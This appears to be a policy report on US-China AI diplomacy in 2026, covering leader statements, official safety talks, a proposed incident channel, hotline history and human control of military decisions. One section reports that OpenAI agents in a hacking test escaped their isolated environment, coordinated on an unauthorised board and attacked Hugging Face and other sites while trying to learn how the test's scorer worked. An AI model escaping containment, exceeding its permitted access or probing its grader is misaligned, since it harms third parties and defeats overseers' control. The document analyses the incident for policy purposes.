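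Trump's account of what he and Xi had agreed on AI in general grew over two days. On 19 November he told NBC that they both thought it good to have at least minimal limits. The Hong Kong reporter 張 (2026) writes in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* that, when asked what the minimum was, Trump replied that they hadn't discussed definitions. A day later, at the White House, he said that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails", explaining that super intelligence "may be too super".

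Trump may have had domestic reasons for this change. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls it a new move from a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win, and links it to a growing number of technical failures in the United States, which had led him to replace his cyber director. The White House did not announce what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

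Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted to regulate AI for safety. UDN's *川普稱與習近平對AI監管有共識 將合作制定安全規範* reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington responded with a statement that repeated the readout almost word for word. The statement did not mention regulation or guardrails, so Beijing has neither denied Trump's claim nor committed itself to it.

### Global rules or rules for two

On the same day as the meeting, Trump told the other APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He called it "almost completely good" but conceded that it had "some bad elements" that needed careful handling, according to VOA. Interfax-Ukraine reports that he also promised to prevent such regulation and compared AI to the industrial revolution.

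The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) overstates the gap between the two leaders' statements that day. In the bilateral meeting, Xi asked for communication and coordination between the two governments, not a global regulator. Trump was willing to accept that, and even to talk about limits, as long as "the two of us" would set them. His phrase "anything to control" weakens his position, because it would rule out his own guardrails if he meant it literally.

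They disagree more about who else should have a say. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi had called for shared governance rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. China gains from including many countries, because many of them use its open-weight models and might support it on standards. The United States has the strongest models and would gain little from putting their regulation to a vote. At his press conference on 20 November, Trump described the two countries as the only leading players, with America first and China second. This description leaves no role for the countries China has been recruiting.

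He also repeated his slogan there, now as "whoever wins SI wins". Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, concludes in a Global Times interview that Washington wants the two countries to manage the risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. This fits what Bessent has been saying all year. Beijing can also accept this position for now, because talking about risks requires little of China, but it would be much harder to accept if the guardrails mainly limited Chinese open-weight models.

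### What is easy to agree and what is missing

The leaders agree most easily on promises that don't require either country to change what it is doing. These include promises to hold meetings and to keep humans in control. The promise of human control appears in some form in Lima, Washington and Shenzhen, as no government wants to announce that it would let machines decide about war. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed in Shenzhen, thinks farm trade is a fairly easy subject for the two countries and AI a contentious one. He expects them to begin with the easy subjects to build trust. They have also begun with the easier steps on AI, which are talks and a channel.

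The agreements are vague about when each promise applies. The September texts don't define an incident, Bessent didn't define a major military operation, and Trump admitted that he and Xi hadn't defined their minimum limits. Vague wording helps rivals agree, since each can explain the result at home in its own way, but it also means neither can show that the other has broken its word. For example, if an American military AI chose a target and an officer approved it in two seconds, both governments could claim that a human had been involved.

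The leaders have so far agreed to discuss the risks of the AI race but not to slow it down, and the agreed texts leave out several subjects. American officials kept advanced chips, the subject Beijing most wants to discuss, out of the September AI talks. Distillation is a major American complaint, but the announced points on AI contain no promise about it. No readout mentions a limit on training or a way to check that each side keeps its promises.

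The two governments also differ in how they record what they agree. The Chinese text from each of Trump's four meetings with Xi mentioned AI, usually in a list of fields for cooperation. Trump's officials put an AI commitment in writing only in September and otherwise left the subject to interviews. Beijing may like to appear as Washington's equal in the most important current technology, while Trump has to avoid appearing to give away a lead. Anyone reading only the American fact sheets would therefore underestimate how much the leaders discuss AI, while Trump's interviews give the impression that they have settled more than they have.

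Even a written promise needs officials to keep working on it. Six months passed between the Woodside summit and the Geneva talks, and about four between the Beijing summit and the first session of the new dialogue. Nothing followed the Lima summit, because the American government changed. The present process depends heavily on Trump and Xi, who enjoy meeting each other. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but his term ends in January 2029.

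### Miami

As of 5 December, the leaders' next chance to put an agreement on AI in writing was the G20 summit at Trump's golf resort in Doral, near Miami. The summit was scheduled for 14 and 15 December, and Trump expected to meet Xi separately there, according to enikos.gr's *G20*. That would be their fourth meeting since May.

The G20 is unlikely to produce rules on AI, given Trump's speech in Shenzhen. Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* that American officials were already trimming the agenda in July and treating the summit as a "backdrop" for the two presidents. Trump's remark about guardrails on 20 November is so far one president's description of a conversation, and further mentions by him alone would not change that. It will have become an agreement if both governments publish similar wording about the guardrails, with a date for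 negotiations.

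## The official safety talks and the incident channel

The American and Chinese governments have held two known sessions of official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. After Geneva, each side issued a press statement. In New York, they planned the incident channel and another round of talks in November. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but only if the two governments agree on what they will report and who will answer, and give the receiver a reason to believe the caller.

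### How a session works

Before a session, officials negotiate the date, the delegates and the subjects. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* describes several such exchanges before the November round, some of them online. Either government can keep a subject off the agenda by refusing to discuss it, as the Americans did with advanced chips in September.

Delegates mostly present positions their governments have already approved, and they can seldom agree to anything new during the meeting. A session therefore tends to end with a separate readout from each side and perhaps a date for the next session. A joint text takes longer because both governments have to approve every word.

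At the Geneva talks on 14 May 2024, the American team consisted of technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent mainly political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* blames this mismatch for the discussion's drift from AI risks to politics and trade, though that is an American view of the meeting. China's supporting delegates came from bodies with technical expertise, including its science and industry ministries, but diplomats led the team.

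In their readouts, Washington called the talks "candid and constructive", and Beijing called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". According to Geopolitechs, Washington also said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. The two governments did not agree on any joint statement, project or rules.

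The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva meeting with leading to the statement on nuclear weapons in Lima six months later. Brookings reports that the meeting concentrated on military uses of AI, which is consistent with that account. But senior officials from the two countries also met at other times that year, so the Geneva meeting may have contributed only a little.

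### From New York to November

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested in May 2026 that new talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they started about four months later. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the session as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, which Yicai, a Chinese business outlet, reported on 24 September. Both men are far more senior than the delegates in Geneva and can raise problems directly with their presidents, but neither is an AI specialist, and they also had many trade issues to cover.

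A Chinese official involved in the talks admitted that time had been very short, so the two sides planned to deal with specific problems in November. The official was speaking to Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*.

In his 10 November speech, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover model testing before release and ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also said that interests would not always coincide, according to The Straits Times.

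The two countries test models for rather different things. A Chinese company must submit a chatbot to officials before offering it to the public, and the standard for this review requires at least 2,000 test questions, many of them about forbidden political content. American testers focus more on whether a model can hack or help build a weapon. China could explain how it makes testing compulsory, and the United States could explain how it looks for dangerous abilities. This exchange would be useful even if both countries kept their test tasks secret.

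Gilad Abiri's 2026 article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, proposes that the dialogue next cover what developers must do before they release a system. The difficulty is on the American side. Bessent said in May that everything the leading companies did with the government on safety had been voluntary, so an American delegate can describe what OpenAI does now but can't promise that it will still do so next year.

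#### Whether the November round took place

The White House announced that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese text read "in November 2026". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. UDN, a Taiwanese news site, later reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November. Abiri's article of 24 November still described the exchange as due that month.

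It is unclear whether the officials met. Neither government appeared to have published a readout of a November session by early December, although both had published accounts of Geneva within about a day and Chinese state media had reported the September session within days. The silence suggests that the round was postponed or produced nothing worth announcing. The date was awkward for Americans because it was the day after Thanksgiving, and the new chip rule had come out 11 days earlier. A short delay would matter little, but failure to set a new date would be a bad sign for the incident channel, because the September session left all the channel's details for later.

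### What the talks could cover

The possible subjects fall into misuse by criminals and terrorists, malfunction, and effects on society.

| Risk | What the governments could share | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by non-state actors | Warnings about criminal groups, checks on buyers of dangerous biological material, a list of abilities to test for | Open-weight models, and the two governments' own hacking |
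| Malfunction | Definitions, accounts of past accidents, exercises with invented scenarios | Companies hold the information, and an admission embarrasses the government that makes it |
| Effects on society | Methods for labelling AI-made content, evidence on jobs | Disagreement about censorship and surveillance |

Bessent cares most about **misuse**. If American investigators found a gang using a Chinese open-weight model to attack hospitals, they could tell Beijing which model and methods the gang used, and the developer could make its next version more resistant. But the developer couldn't fix the copies already in circulation, so Washington would soon ask China to stop publishing the most capable weights. Chinese scholars such as Cai Cuihong already object to that. Any serious agreement on misuse would burden Chinese companies more than American ones, and Beijing would want something in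 return.

Another reason hacking is an awkward subject is that the attackers are sometimes governments. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. A government won't share evidence that leads back to its own spies. Biological weapons are easier to discuss, because both governments oppose terrorists who want them and neither gains from hiding what it knows about such people.

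Malfunction looks like the most promising subject. Neither country wants AI agents to escape control, whoever made them, and the burdens fall more evenly on the two sides. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suggests that officials practise responding to an invented accident, either together or in parallel. The exercises would require no real secrets and would show both sides whom to call.

Chinese experts are ready to discuss this risk, even though many of them oppose slowing down. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports on a forum in Hong Kong in early December. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said that development matters above all. But he would accept restrictions on systems that can exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals, which is close to what worries American safety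 researchers. Gong Ke, the head of a Chinese institute for AI strategy, recommended treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reporting.

Aviation is a good comparison, partly because the two countries have already worked together on a crash investigation. When a China Eastern Airlines Boeing jet crashed in March 2022, killing 132 people, American investigators helped their Chinese colleagues read the flight recorders. Two months later, The Wall Street Journal reported that American officials believed someone in the cockpit had crashed the plane deliberately. China had not published such a finding. American and Chinese specialists can evidently work together on an accident, but information from the data a government shares may be leaked to the press.

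**Effects on society** include fraud, faked videos, job losses and surveillance. Since September 2025, China has required companies to label AI-made content visibly and in the data hidden inside a file. Several Western companies use a different hidden label. If each country's software could read the other's labels, fakes made in one country would be easier to spot in the other, and neither country would give away anything valuable. However, labels are easy to remove, and a label that identifies the author could help the police find a dissident. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua also wants to discuss employment. Nothing prevents that, but rivals hardly need a special channel to discuss jobs.

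### What Track 2 talks have produced

Scholars and former officials have gone further than the governments. The most ambitious series of talks is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which has brought together leading scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell from the West and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin from China.

| Meeting | What the participants called for |
|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Developers to spend at least a third of their research budget on safety |
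| Beijing, March 2024 | Five "red lines" that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency preparations by governments, safety guarantees from developers, and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Proof from developers that advanced systems remain under human control |

The red lines prohibit AI systems from copying or improving themselves without human approval, seeking power improperly, helping design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out seriously harmful cyberattacks on their own, or deceiving their makers. Scientists from both countries signed the list, but neither government has adopted it.

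The list also shows how much work is left after people agree on a principle. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face by themselves in July 2026. Whether this crossed the line on cyberattacks depends on whether the damage was serious enough, and the scientists set no figure for that.

The dialogue between Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution has been more modest and probably more useful to officials. At its 13th round, in Dubai in November 2025, more than 30 participants worked through hypothetical cases to find out what each side meant by "loss of control". The meeting concentrated on a scheme for sorting AI risks into tiers, according to *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) from CISS, the Tsinghua centre that helps run the dialogue. Ten months later, Yuyuan Tantian listed shared categories and levels of risk as the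 first subject for the official talks. This could be a coincidence, since anyone planning such talks would soon need definitions. But it is the kind of result one hopes for from Track 2, and officials can now use work that took years.

Companies have held private meetings too. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023, with the knowledge of the American and Chinese governments.

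The Chinese participants in these dialogues are usually closer to their government than the Americans are to theirs. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, for example, has led an official committee of experts on AI governance. Many of the Americans served under Democratic presidents or work at universities, so the Trump administration has less reason to listen to them. A consensus among these experts may therefore reach officials in Beijing but not the White House.

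### Whose rules, and in which body

The dispute over global rules that appeared in Geneva has since become one about institutions. China wants the United Nations to play the central role. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. It would work on common rules and help poorer countries use AI. A new body in Shanghai would give China more influence than it has in the UN, although Beijing presents the two as complementary.

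In August 2025, the UN created a panel of 40 scientists to assess the evidence on AI and a regular meeting where all member states can discuss how to govern it. A month later, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies.

The United States prefers smaller groups that it can lead. In 2024 it helped start a network of government testing institutes that includes allies such as Britain and Japan but not China. In 2025 it also began promoting exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to software, so that other countries would build on American technology. Like China, it is recruiting partners, but it offers them the best products, while China offers open models and a say in decisions.

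The practical problem for the AI Dialogue is what happens to anything the two governments agree on. Yuyuan Tantian wants more countries to have a voice, and Cai rejects "a closed club" of a few technological powers. Trump wants the United States and China to decide between themselves. The two governments could still define an incident together and let other countries adopt the definition later, through whatever body they choose.

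American officials also have no obvious Chinese counterpart on testing. The United States has a single testing office, CAISI. In February 2025, China launched an association of universities, laboratories and state institutes to represent it abroad on AI safety. To compare test methods, American officials would first have to find out which member does the testing and which can speak for the government.

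### How an incident channel could work

In September the governments agreed that an incident channel should exist, but little else about it is public. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that no public statement identified who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

#### What counts as an incident

The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks whether an incident means a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI, or a market crash. A very narrow definition would miss important cases, while a very wide one would overwhelm the channel with trivial reports. One public database recorded 233 AI incidents in 2024, many of them faked images or chatbots that gave harmful advice.

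California's law on frontier models, for example, requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or injury. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so that clause would not have covered it, though a separate clause on models that deceive their developers might have.

The channel's purpose suggests a better test. A government should report an event if an AI system may have acted inside the other country's networks without permission, or if the effects could reach the other country and look like an attack. This test doesn't depend on the amount of damage, which nobody knows in the first hours.

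#### Who calls whom

A warning starts with the company that notices something has gone wrong. The company tells its own government, which checks the account and calls the other government, which then alerts the organisation under attack. A delay at any step can make the warning useless.

The two countries also have very different reporting deadlines. Since November 2025, China has required most operators to report a serious cyber incident within four hours, and operators of critical systems to do so within one hour. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical AI incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. If an American system attacked a Chinese company, Chinese officials might know about it two weeks before any American official did.

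So the channel must also let the victim's government ask questions such as "Is one of your companies running this?" The other government could then start the search among its own companies. The governments will need technical staff on call around the clock who can reach senior officials quickly. The State Department would be a more natural place for this office than the Treasury, which leads the American side of the dialogue, because it already runs a centre that exchanges messages with Russia about nuclear weapons at all hours. In China, the Foreign Ministry, the Commerce Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration could each claim the job.

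#### What the caller has to disclose

A first warning can be short. It might tell the other government that AI agents being tested at an American company entered a certain network, when and how they got in, which internet addresses they came from, and that the company has shut them down. The receiving government can use this information immediately, without knowing how the company trained the model or what the test was meant to measure.

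Yuyuan Tantian wants the two sides to agree in advance on deadlines, the information they must share, and what happens if one of them fails to report. The last point is the hardest because the likely penalty is for the other government to stop reporting too, which hurts both.

#### How the receiver tells an accident from an attack

A government that had attacked on purpose could call and claim it was an accident. The receiver therefore has to ask how likely the same message would be in each case. By Bayes' rule,

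odds of attack after the message = odds before × P(message | attack) / P(message | accident)

Suppose Beijing finds intruders from American addresses in a Chinese network and puts the chance of an attack at 80% and of an accident at 20%. The next table uses invented figures to show which kinds of message would help.

| What Washington does | Chance if it was an accident | Chance if it was an attack | Beijing's new estimate of an attack |
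|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 10% | 65% | 96% |
| Calls but gives no details | 20% | 30% | 86% |
| Calls and reveals the software flaws the intruders used | 70% | 5% | 22% |

A vague call makes matters slightly worse, because Beijing expects an innocent caller to explain more. Revealing the flaws helps a great deal, because the victim can then repair them and a real attacker would lose its access. Other actions that would set an attacker back include returning stolen data and letting outside experts read the agents' logs.

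In the first row, silence suggests guilt only if Beijing believes that Washington would know about an accident. If the company hadn't noticed the accident yet, an innocent Washington might stay silent 90% of the time in the first week, and Beijing's estimate would be 74% rather than 80%. A channel that makes each government expect prompt warnings could therefore raise suspicion after an accident that nobody has noticed. The two governments should tell each other that early silence is weak evidence of guilt.

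### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when the agents escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported its investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked.

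The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found only on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably been responsible.

Suppose that the agents had attacked ModelScope, a similar site that Alibaba runs in China. Alibaba's engineers would have seen hundreds of intruders working together from American addresses. They would have had to report this within hours, so Beijing would have known by 12 July. The attack would have looked to Beijing like another NSA operation, because China's Ministry of State Security had accused the NSA in October 2025 of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time.

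Without a channel, Chinese diplomats would probably have protested, and American officials would have denied everything in good faith, because OpenAI didn't yet know what had happened. When the truth came out on 20 July, it would have sounded like an excuse invented after the fact, and OpenAI's 2025 contract with the Pentagon would have made it even less convincing. The Straits Times quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who finds it unclear how either government would assure the other in such a case that no deliberate attack was under way.

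With a channel, Beijing could have sent the addresses and times to Washington on 12 July. American officials could have asked the cloud company that owned the addresses which customer was using them. That could have shortened the attack by a day at most, but OpenAI might have learned about a week earlier that its own agents were responsible. This would be the channel's biggest benefit, and it depends more on the victim asking than on the country responsible giving a warning.

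After that, Washington would have had to convince Beijing that spies were not behind the attack. It could have handed over the flaws that the agents had used and some of their messages about the scorer. Those messages would have been good evidence, because the agents had spent three days trying to find out how a test graded them, and spies rarely do that. They would also have shown Beijing how an unreleased American model plans an attack, so OpenAI would have wanted to redact much of their content. Alibaba's engineers could have compared the rest with their own records, though records from the attacker's side are easy to forge. METR's report might have helped, but it came out six weeks after the attack and METR is American.

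The channel would not have prevented the break-in, and might not even have covered it, because both companies were American. A definition that excluded it would be a mistake, since Chinese developers keep many of their models on Hugging Face and would have wanted to know whether the agents had tampered with them. The agents also got into other websites, including an Australian government data portal, so other countries could use such a channel too.

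### Hotlines that worked and calls that went unanswered

The Moscow–Washington line was set up because messages had moved too slowly during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the Americans needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963 and opened it that August. It used teleprinters because a written message is harder to misunderstand than a conversation through interpreters and gives the reader time to think. Operators sent test messages every hour.

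The hotline proved useful in the June 1967 war between Israel and its neighbours, and an AI incident channel would do a very similar job. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake, and the United States sent aircraft towards it from a carrier in the Mediterranean. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate. The Soviet Union had ships nearby and might otherwise have thought that the Americans were joining the war.

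In 1971 Washington and Moscow each promised to tell the other at once about an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. In 1987 they created centres with permanent staff to exchange messages, and in 2013 they extended this system to cyber incidents. The Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. Moscow received the warning but kept denying responsibility.

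The hotlines between America and China have a much worse record. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane in April 2001, the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who didn't take his calls. The two defence ministries agreed on a telephone link in 2008. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the White House's top official for Asia, complained that calls on the hotline rang in empty rooms. In August 2022 China cancelled several sets of military talks after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin.

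There are two main explanations. Chinese officers can't discuss a crisis before the party leadership has decided what to say, so answering early is risky for them. Some Chinese strategists also dislike crisis lines on principle. They see American patrols near China as the cause of the danger, and they think a hotline encourages those patrols in the way a seat belt might encourage a reckless driver to go faster.

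Both explanations apply less to AI accidents. The unanswered military calls were mostly requests for China to explain itself or calm down. A call about runaway agents would give China information it could use to protect its own networks, and a technical office could record it without committing the government to anything. Beijing therefore has good reason to answer. It is more doubtful that Beijing would call if a Chinese system caused the trouble. In December 2019, the World Health Organization first learned of a new pneumonia in Wuhan from a notice on the city health authority's website, not from a report by the Chinese government.

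*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Operators of the US–Soviet hotline, set up in 1963, developed such a habit by exchanging hourly test messages. A technical office in each country could do the same by sending the other a test alert every week and a simulated incident every few months. Each office would soon learn whether anyone was there to respond.

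### Objections to talking

Some American critics suspect that China uses talks to stall. A negotiating government may hesitate to impose new controls, which helps the side that is behind. Chinese critics can complain that Washington talks about shared risks while it tightens the chip rules. The events of 2026 give more support to the Chinese complaint. The United States issued its toughest rule on rented chips between the first session and the date reported for the second, so the dialogue evidently didn't prevent new controls. The talks could still delay safety measures at home if politicians cite them as proof that they are dealing with the problem.

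Either side can also use the talks to gather intelligence. A delegate who asks several questions about one kind of cyberattack shows what his government fears or what its models can do. The incident channel would have the same weakness. Beijing could describe a real NSA operation, ask whether it was an accident, and learn something from a hesitant answer. Washington could deal with this by giving the same reply every time it finds no accident: that no company has reported one. In the meetings, the side with more technical experts has more to give away, and in Geneva that was the American side. But each country's intelligence agencies already watch the other's AI companies closely, and a few days of prepared statements probably add little to what they know.

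The fear that one government will use the talks as a bargaining chip has the most evidence. In 2022 China suspended the military talks because of a dispute over Taiwan, along with unrelated talks on climate change. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The AI Dialogue is part of the trade consultations, so it is just as exposed to suspension over other disputes. Brookings lists the dialogue's connection with chip controls among the questions the two governments still have to settle.

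Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks. The talks could therefore end if another Chinese model shook that confidence.

The governments could protect the channel by keeping it separate from the dialogue. Ministers could then cancel a meeting in protest while the technical offices kept exchanging weekly tests. Moscow and Washington kept their line open through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, even though they broke off much other contact. China has not protected its military lines with the United States in this way, so it would have to make an exception for AI.

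## Keeping humans in control of military and nuclear decisions

In Lima in 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to keep humans, not AI, in control of nuclear weapons. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the two countries' presidents agreed in Shenzhen in 2026 to keep humans in control of military decisions in general. The nuclear pledge suits both governments, and they will probably keep it. The Shenzhen pledge will restrain them much less, because its terms are undefined, neither side can check the other's compliance, and both militaries want AI partly to act faster.

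### What the nuclear pledge covers

Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House text quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. They also wanted to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", but this wording does not prohibit anything specific.

The nuclear sentence is clearer, but it covers only the final decision, not the warnings and advice that lead up to it. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles. He was right; sunlight on clouds had triggered the alarm. If Soviet leaders had received an AI assessment that an attack was 99% certain, they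 would still have made the decision themselves, but with much less reason to doubt the alarm. An intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour, so they would have had only minutes to question the assessment.

American policy has gone further than the Lima pledge with China. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. The Lima pledge leaves out the informing stage, where AI is most likely to enter nuclear command.

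Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin had a chance to extend the pledge to Russia when they met in Shenzhen. None of the four points in their joint declaration concerns AI, according to the summary in Ozimek's *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (2026). The three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has always refused three-way talks on cutting nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'. That objection doesn't apply to a rule about AI, which would work the same way whatever an arsenal's size.

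### What "major" and "involved" could mean

The only known wording of the Shenzhen pledge is what Bessent told CNBC. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne quotes him saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He later said that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

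These versions permit very different things:

| What the human does | Example | Does it satisfy Bessent's wording? |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each target | An officer confirms every vehicle before a drone fires | Yes, every version |
| Approves a type of target | A commander lets drones attack any missile launcher in a valley for 12 hours | Yes for launching an operation, doubtful for "any military decisions" |
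| Approves a whole campaign | A president orders an air war, and machines choose all the targets | Only the version about launching an operation |
| Watches and can intervene | A sailor supervises a gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself | Only if watching counts as involvement |

"Major" is just as unclear. Firing a single missile is a small action, but it could start a war if the missile hit an American aircraft carrier. TechRadar points out that the governments still have to decide which operations count and how much human participation is enough.

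Requiring a person to approve every shot would be unworkable. A missile flying just above the waves comes over a ship's horizon about 25 kilometres away, which leaves 83 seconds before impact if it travels at 300 metres a second and 29 seconds at 850 metres a second. The US and Chinese navies both have guns that can fire at such missiles automatically, and neither is likely to give them up. A serious agreement would have to allow automatic defence against missiles while restricting automatic attacks on people and on anything whose loss could escalate a conflict.

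### One decision, from sensor to strike

Suppose that a drone is searching for mobile missile launchers that will drive away in 20 minutes. The area contains 1,000 vehicles, and 20 of them are launchers. The drone's AI recognises 95% of launchers and mistakes 2% of other vehicles for launchers. The chance that a marked vehicle really is a launcher is then

0.95 × 20 / (0.95 × 20 + 0.02 × 980) ≈ 49%

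The AI marks 19 launchers and about 20 harmless vehicles. An officer who knows only that the system finds 95% of launchers could easily assume that nearly every marked vehicle is a launcher.

| Stage | What the AI does | What a human could check |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, hours earlier | Suggests where to search | Whether the area has schools, or civilian lorries that look like launchers |
| Recognition | Marks 39 vehicles | The picture of each vehicle, for about 30 seconds, but not what is inside |
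| Choice of weapon | Assigns a missile to each vehicle | Whether a protected building stands nearby, if the list is up to date |
| Approval | Recommends the strikes | Whether each recommendation looks sensible, but hardly how the AI reached it |
| Flight, a few minutes | Steers the missile | Whether a bus has arrived, if the radio link still works |
| Afterwards | Compares pictures from before and after | Almost everything, but too late for this strike |

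People have the most time during planning and the least at the moment of approval, so a pledge that only required an officer to press a button would involve a human when they could do the least good. Waiting for a second sensor to check the target would help far more. If that sensor had the same error rates and its errors were independent, both sensors would mistake fewer than one harmless vehicle for a launcher on average, and the attackers would miss only one more launcher. In practice, the same decoy might fool both sensors, and the launchers might leave before the drone could look again.

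Evidence suggests that a human presence alone is not enough to keep humans in control. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system had operated largely automatically and that the crews had been trained to trust its software. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could similarly come to rely on AI recommendations.

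### The American rules

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The original 2012 wording, which FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) quotes, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A commander could meet that standard by approving a type of target for 12 hours.

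The Pentagon's directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. Supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it in an emergency. The directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the dangers. It also doesn't cover autonomous hacking tools (DefenseScoop, 2023), an exemption that matters more now that AI models can carry out long attacks on computer networks by themselves.

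Trump ordered a new version on 5 June 2026. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the Pentagon had 90 days to write it and must review it every year. No new text appeared to be public by early December, so the 2023 version still seems to apply. CSIS argues that the new rules should treat the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. That would be an improvement, because the most important mistakes in the example above occur in the software that recognises vehicles, wherever it runs.

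In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg obtained and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports on. The doctrine describes an expected move from systems in which humans start an action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That reply describes current practice, so it can be true even if the doctrine is right about the future. But the doctrine would be hard to reconcile with a strict reading of what Bessent announced seven months later.

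The Pentagon also resisted a similar limit at home. In early 2026, Anthropic wanted its contract to bar its models from fully autonomous weapons, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted on any use the Pentagon considered lawful. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls the government's measures against the company unprecedented. Hegseth may have objected mainly to a supplier setting the terms, but the dispute suggests he would not welcome a binding limit from Beijing either.

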